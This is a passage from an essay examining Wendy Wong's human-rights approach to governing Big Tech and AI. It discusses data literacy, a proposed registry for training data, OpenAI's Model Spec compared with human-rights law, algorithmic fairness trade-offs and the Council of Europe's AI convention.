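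The European Union got a faster response from Meta on a different matter. In November 2026, Meta settled a case under the Digital Services Act and avoided a fine by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content in two clicks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*. One settlement doesn't show that law always works better than advice, and easier reporting would not have helped the councillor, whose reports arrived but went unread. Still, unlike the Oversight Board, the EU does not depend on Meta for its budget.

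### Power without authority

Wong's 2025 lectures, "What Kind of Governor is Big Tech?", give a reason to expect this weakness. The abstract from UBC (2025) distinguishes power, which gets people to do what they otherwise would not, from authority, which depends on people thinking the governor is in the right. Political scientists usually say that states have both, while other governors, such as NGOs, rely on authority. Amnesty International, for example, can't force anyone to act, so it needs people to believe it. Wong argues that technology companies are unusual because they govern by power, which comes from people's reliance on their products in daily life.

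According to the abstract in McMaster University's *Research in Progress Seminar* (2025), Wong sorts this power into four types, borrowed from the political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall. Meta illustrates each type. Compulsory power is direct control, such as closing someone's account. Institutional power works indirectly, through rules such as the community standards. Structural power lies in the positions people occupy, here as sources of the data that Meta collects. Productive power shapes what people take to be normal or true, as a news feed can.

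On this view, the Oversight Board looks like an attempt to gain legitimacy by citing human-rights law. Meta had the power to remove a president's account, but few people thought it had the right to, and the board's rulings could make such decisions more legitimate. The board has no control over most of Meta's underlying power, including its collection of data.

Wong wants something stronger. In a lecture summarised by Carleton University, she called on policymakers and citizens to "govern the governors" in ways that go beyond corporate regulation. Her website lists a Globe and Mail article from 23 January 2026 titled "It's time Big Tech is held accountable for governing our lives" (Wendy H. Wong's website). Her next book, *Mirrored States*, will offer a strategy drawn from international relations, according to CookeMcDermid's *Canadian English rights to Wendy Wong's MIRRORED STATES*.

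### A right to data literacy

Wong's remedy for the public is a right to data literacy, which she derives from the right to education in Article 26 of the UDHR. Education has long included reading and arithmetic because people need them to function in society, and she thinks it should now include understanding data for the same reason.

Data literacy, as Wong uses the term, means understanding why a computer or phone does what it does, rather than knowing how to use one. Pupils would also learn how many choices people made before a chatbot produced an answer: which data to use, how to program the system and what to assume about the world. Nobody would have to become a data scientist. Wong says community programmes already teach these basics to people without technical training.

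Schools are the obvious place to teach data literacy, and Wong credits Estonia as a leader in teaching it extensively. Estonia began putting its schools online in the 1990s under its Tiger Leap programme, and added programming for young children in 2012. Its experience shows that a small country can change what its schools teach within a generation. But programming is not quite what Wong has in mind, since a child can learn to code without asking who collects data about her.

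New curricula take years, and countries differ in who provides basic education. Wong therefore turns to libraries, which already help people learn to read and are open to adults who left school long ago. She wants governments to fund them as stewards of data and data literacy. In 2025 she spoke about her work to the Canadian Urban Libraries Council and the British Columbia Library Association.

This proposal avoids the legal gap that weakens Wong's case against the companies. States already owe people an education, so a right to data literacy would be a claim against states, which human-rights law binds. It also means taxpayers would pay to explain systems that companies profit from.

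One objection is that an informed person still can't bargain with a platform. The councillor knew the video was fake, reported it and appealed, and nobody at Meta reviewed it. Someone who understands how Instagram ranks posts gets the same terms of service as someone who doesn't, and can only accept them or leave.

Wong would accept much of this, since she thinks that literacy means something only within the groups people live in. In response, she hopes activists will lead collective action. People usually organise when a group is small enough for each member to feel invested, so datafication is a hard case because it affects everyone. Activists who take on such a case, whom political scientists call norm entrepreneurs, promote an idea in a few places until it spreads and governments start making policy around it. But people first have to realise that they have a stake. Wong thinks most data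 sources have not, and literacy is meant to help them do so.

Data literacy does not make organising any easier. The campaign against land mines, one of Wong's models, relied on committed organisations and visible injuries, not on public understanding of explosives. Harm from data is harder to see, so teaching probably matters more here, but campaigners could start now with the people who already understand. A group could give the public something to organise around by collecting cases like the councillor's and publishing how often a human at Meta had read the complaint.

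## Training data for AI: human rights compared with ethics principles and technical fixes

Data literacy and campaigning mostly help people once a company has their data. For AI, Wong wants governments to act earlier, while the company is still deciding what to collect. Writing in The Conversation in 2024, she divides AI into algorithms, data and computing power, and argues that governments should focus on data, where they are strongest. Algorithms and computing power change too quickly for legislators to keep up, but governments have long experience collecting data and restricting access to it. In Canada and the United States, for example, researchers can see individual census responses only through certain university data centres.

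The census also shows why collecting data is never neutral. The US government changed its race and ethnicity categories in 2024 and recognised new groups, which alters the counts for the old ones. Those counts affect how officials distribute public programmes and draw election districts.

Wong presents data regulation as a complement to other rules, calling it "equally important" and describing current efforts as incomplete. The EU's AI Act bans or restricts some uses of AI, but she says that banning a system does nothing about the data a company has already gathered. This is mostly right, although the Act also prohibits AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or CCTV footage. Her position is milder than in 2023, when she argued for a pause in AI development in a Globe and Mail article (UBC News, *Putting AI on pause gives us time to regroup around human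 rights*).

### A registry for data about people

Wong's most concrete proposal is a national or even global registry for companies that want to collect potentially sensitive data about people. Suppose a company finds that its face-recognition software makes too many false matches among West Africans, and wants a million more West African faces to train it on. The registry would work roughly like this:

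1. The company applies and explains why it needs the photographs. If it plans to make them widely accessible, it has to justify that too and add safeguards.
2. The registry reviews the application and allows or refuses it.
3. Any permission covers a limited time or purpose, so the company could not reuse the faces to target advertising.
4. Regulators look for collections and uses that the registry never approved, and punish the companies responsible.

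Wong wants the process to be onerous, because some companies would then decide the data were not worth the paperwork. She would let regulators cite human rights as grounds for refusal where the rules are ambiguous. She also suggests enforcing existing data minimisation rules, which require companies to collect no more data than they need, more strictly worldwide.

Europe tried something similar with its 1995 data-protection directive, which required organisations to notify an authority before processing personal data. The GDPR dropped that general duty because it had created costs without always improving protection. Wong's registry would be stronger because it could reject applications, but it would need enough staff to review them properly.

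Language models would be the hardest case. A developer that copies billions of web pages cannot list the people mentioned in them, let alone explain why it needs each person's data. Wong does not say whether the registry should treat the whole collection as a single application, which would make the review almost meaningless, or refuse general scraping altogether.

Time limits raise another difficulty, because deleting a photograph does not remove what a model has learned from it. Regulators can address this by treating the model as part of the breach. In 2021 a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. A registry would also have to cover old collections. Otherwise it would protect the companies that already hold the most data, the imbalance that worries Wong, Duncan and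 Lake.

### The people in the data

Wong has since applied her argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) surveys the evidence for eight points that might surprise policymakers. Two of them are that the models predictably become more capable as developers invest more, even without new ideas, and that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably as investment grows. Wong's website lists her reply, "Don't Forget That There Are People in the Data", published in the journal *Critical AI*. The title is a fair criticism of Bowman's list, since none of the eight points is about the people whose words the models learn from.

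Bowman's points support Wong's case for regulating data in one respect. If nobody can predict what a larger model will do, a law that lists forbidden applications will tend to fall out of date, and controlling the training data looks more attractive.

They also weaken Wong's argument that understanding biases in the data lets people anticipate problems in a system's outputs. Bowman's seventh point is that a model need not express the values found in its training text, partly because developers can train it further. An official reading an application to the registry could therefore judge how collection would affect the people recorded, but would find it much harder to judge how the finished model would behave. Regulating data is a better way to protect data sources than to make AI safe in general.

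In Canada, Wong has had little success so far. In 2024 she cited the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as an example of governments focusing on uses of AI. The Act died in early 2025, Fung writes in *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*. That left Canada with many non-binding frameworks and no binding rules, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation*. In October 2025, according to UBC Okanagan's summary, Wong and Valérie Kindarji argued in the Montreal Gazette that the country's next AI strategy must not leave citizens behind.

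In the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), ministers promise a prosperous future "guided by our values". Wong replied in *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news* (The Source, 2026) that they barely discuss those values and treat data about Canadians as a "strategic national asset". By her count, about $2.1 billion of the strategy's $2.3 billion goes to AI companies, infrastructure and partnerships, and $50 million goes to research on AI safety.

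Her criticism of the strategy creates a problem for the registry. In 2024 she wanted governments to control data because they are good at managing it. But a government that regards data as a national asset has a reason to approve its collection, so the registry would need to be independent of the ministers who promote AI.

### Who wrote the standard

Wong's complaint about undefined values is also a common complaint about AI ethics principles. In her 2024 article, she says that human rights give regulators a "legitimate justification" for disallowing data collection, but she doesn't directly compare human rights with ethics principles. Eileen Donahoe and Megan MacDuffee Metzger made a fuller case in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2019), arguing that the human rights framework already has international recognition and sets out roles for governments and companies. Kate Jones, in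 the Chatham House paper *AI governance and human rights* (2023), argued that human rights should be the baseline because they come with procedures for accountability and remedy, which ethics principles usually lack.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is a useful test of their argument because it is more detailed than most ethics principles and has more practical effect. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company announced a reorganised version based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

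| | Human-rights law | OpenAI's Model Spec | A technical fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Delegates of states | OpenAI | The developer's engineers |
| Who agreed to it? | 48 states voted for the UDHR and eight abstained; more than 170 have joined the main treaty on civil and political rights | OpenAI | The developer, and perhaps its customer |
| Who can change it? | States, by treaty; courts, by interpretation | OpenAI | The developer |
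| What happens on breach? | A state may have to answer to a court or UN committee; a company answers only if national law reaches it | OpenAI can retrain the model | The developer can repair the system, if it notices |

Human rights best address the questions about authorship and consent. OpenAI can consult whomever it likes, but it needed no one's permission to retire much of the Spec's detailed style guidance. Human agency is close to Wong's autonomy, but equality and community are not among the five values. The Spec covers what models do, so it gives little help to someone who objects to being in the training data.

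Treaties and OpenAI's Spec are more evenly matched in how they deal with breaches than Jones's argument suggests. OpenAI can train a model to follow the Spec, which affects every user at once, while a treaty has no such direct effect on a chatbot. But OpenAI both writes the Spec and judges whether its models meet it, and an outsider who thinks a model has fallen short can only complain.

### What arithmetic leaves open

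Wong objects to technical fixes because fairness and equality are unsettled ideas, which neither algorithms nor more data can easily resolve. An invented example of tenant screening shows why.

Suppose a program assesses two groups of 1,000 rental applicants each. In group A, 100 people will fall behind on the rent, compared with 300 in group B, perhaps because people in group B earn less. The program treats the groups equally by two measures. In each group, it flags 60% of the people who will pay late, and 60% of the people it flags do pay late.

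It flags 100 people in group A, 40 of them wrongly, which is 4.4% of the group's 900 reliable tenants. It flags 300 people in group B, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17.1% of the group's 700 reliable tenants. A reliable tenant in group B is almost four times as likely to lose the flat as one in group A.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relationship in 2017:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

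Here p is the share of the group that will pay late, v is the share of flags that are correct, and t is the share of late payers the program catches. If v and t are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless every flag is correct. The developer can equalise these rates only by making the groups unequal on another measure. More data may reduce mistakes, but somebody still has to decide which inequality matters most.

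Human-rights law doesn't make that decision in advance either. It prohibits discrimination without specifying an error rate. Where national law gives effect to it, however, it can give the rejected tenant a forum in which to demand that the landlord justify the gap. Technical work is still valuable. If the British Home Office's replacement face-search algorithm performs as well in use as in tests, it will protect more people from false matches than another declaration would.

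### When the values conflict

The company that wants photographs of West African faces has a good argument based on equality, since better training data might prevent wrongful arrests. The people in the photographs could object, on grounds of autonomy and dignity, that nobody asked them. Wong's four values support both sides and don't determine which should prevail.

The United Nations University has raised the general objection that rights conflict and that settling those conflicts takes ethical reasoning. Human-rights lawyers have a partial reply. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, can never be restricted. Many others can be restricted only as far as necessary, a test that Meta's Oversight Board borrows. In this case, the registry would ask whether the company could reach the same accuracy with fewer faces, or with paid volunteers. If it could, scraping strangers' photographs would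 be unnecessary and the registry should refuse.

If too few people volunteered, the registry would have to weigh the intrusion against the arrests it might prevent, and the objection would then be correct. But this weakens the case for human rights less than it seems to, because human rights were never an alternative to ethics. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) describes them as moral claims supported by widely shared human interests. The advantage of the legal framework is that officials must give reasons for their decision, which someone can challenge.

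Leaving the weighing to AI would lose that advantage. Researchers at EuroSafe AI tested eleven major language models in eight languages on 1,152 invented scenarios in which rights from the UDHR were at stake. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more often than on civil and political ones, and endorsed restrictions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian. A person's rights should not depend on the language of the question, so a model that has learned the text of the UDHR still cannot be trusted to apply it.

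### Weak enforcement and borrowed language

Anna Su, a law professor at the University of Toronto, warned in 2022 that human-rights law is weakly enforced and that others can co-opt it. Enforcement is weak in the United States, for example, where many of the leading AI developers are based. The country joined the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1992 but declared that the treaty's substantive articles would not take effect in its courts without further legislation, so an American whose data ended up in a training set cannot sue OpenAI under the treaty.

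Co-optation is harder to prove. A company can adopt the language of rights and gain respectability while changing very little. In 2026 Microsoft signed an agreement with the Council of Europe (2026) to cooperate on promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The agreement could help the company's engineers understand the law better, or it could give Microsoft influence over how officials interpret it, but the signing alone is not evidence of either.

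Outside critics make co-optation harder, which is one reason Wong puts so much hope in NGOs. Campaigners have begun to hold the industry to a standard the industry didn't write, with Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026), a report on the human-rights costs of generative AI. They could also criticise OpenAI for breaking its own Spec, but OpenAI could respond by revising it.

Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, objects more broadly that no major regulatory regime now serves human rights. The most likely exception is the EU, though its AI Act takes much of its design from product-safety law. Human rights may still be the right standard, but Wong can't count on an existing regulator to apply them and has to explain why a government would create one.

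### Old rights or new ones

Supporters of human rights often say the existing framework is sufficient. An article in Just Security argues that algorithmic systems "do not necessarily warrant new rights", particularly where they only increase the speed and scale of familiar harms. Wong is less satisfied with the existing framework and wants states to recognise a right to data literacy. The abstract of her Woods lecture (Munk School, 2025) refers to "new and unique challenges" to human rights from AI.

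The main advantage of human rights over the Model Spec is that states have already agreed to them, but the more Wong updates the framework, the less she can rely on that agreement. The 48 states that voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights accepted a right to education, but none of them voted for data literacy or a registry.

Separating the content of the rights from the question of who must respect them eases the tension. The rights to dignity and equality already cover a face in a training set, and data literacy is a modest extension of schooling. But the treaties bind states, so holding AI developers to them requires new law. Supporters who call the framework sufficient tend to overlook this.

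### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, has tried to write that law. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. In its explanatory report, the Council presents the convention as a common framework for applying obligations that states already have.

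Wong would welcome much of the Council of Europe's (2024) text. Article 7 requires states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system, another principle covers non-discrimination, and the preamble recognises the need to promote digital literacy. None of the principles is specifically about community, though Article 5 protects people's access to public debate.

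The convention is much weaker on companies. States must apply it to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf. For other private bodies, each state must "address risks and impacts", but it may choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and can change that choice later. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted this unequal treatment.

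Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts of the convention and found that negotiators had gradually lowered the level of protection, partly by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly. The drafting group's meetings were confidential, although the monitoring group Statewatch has published some states' comments on an early draft. An earlier feasibility study had given reasons for a loose framework: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

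According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 21 parties had signed the convention by October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

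How the convention applies to companies depends largely on each government. Norway has promised to apply the principles to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, which already allows it to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI therefore has to take European law seriously with or without the convention. The United States has signed the convention but made no declaration about companies.

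Stoyanova thinks the convention could also guide the development of human-rights standards more generally. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties when it interprets its own, so the convention's principles could affect judgments against states that fail to protect people from AI. This would be slow and indirect, but it wouldn't require companies to sign anything.

The convention leaves out national defence and lets states exclude activities that protect national security, but the most serious gap for Wong's purposes is its exemption for research. It does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights. A company gathering a million faces for an unreleased product could argue that it falls outside the convention at the stage when Wong's registry would require the company to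 apply.
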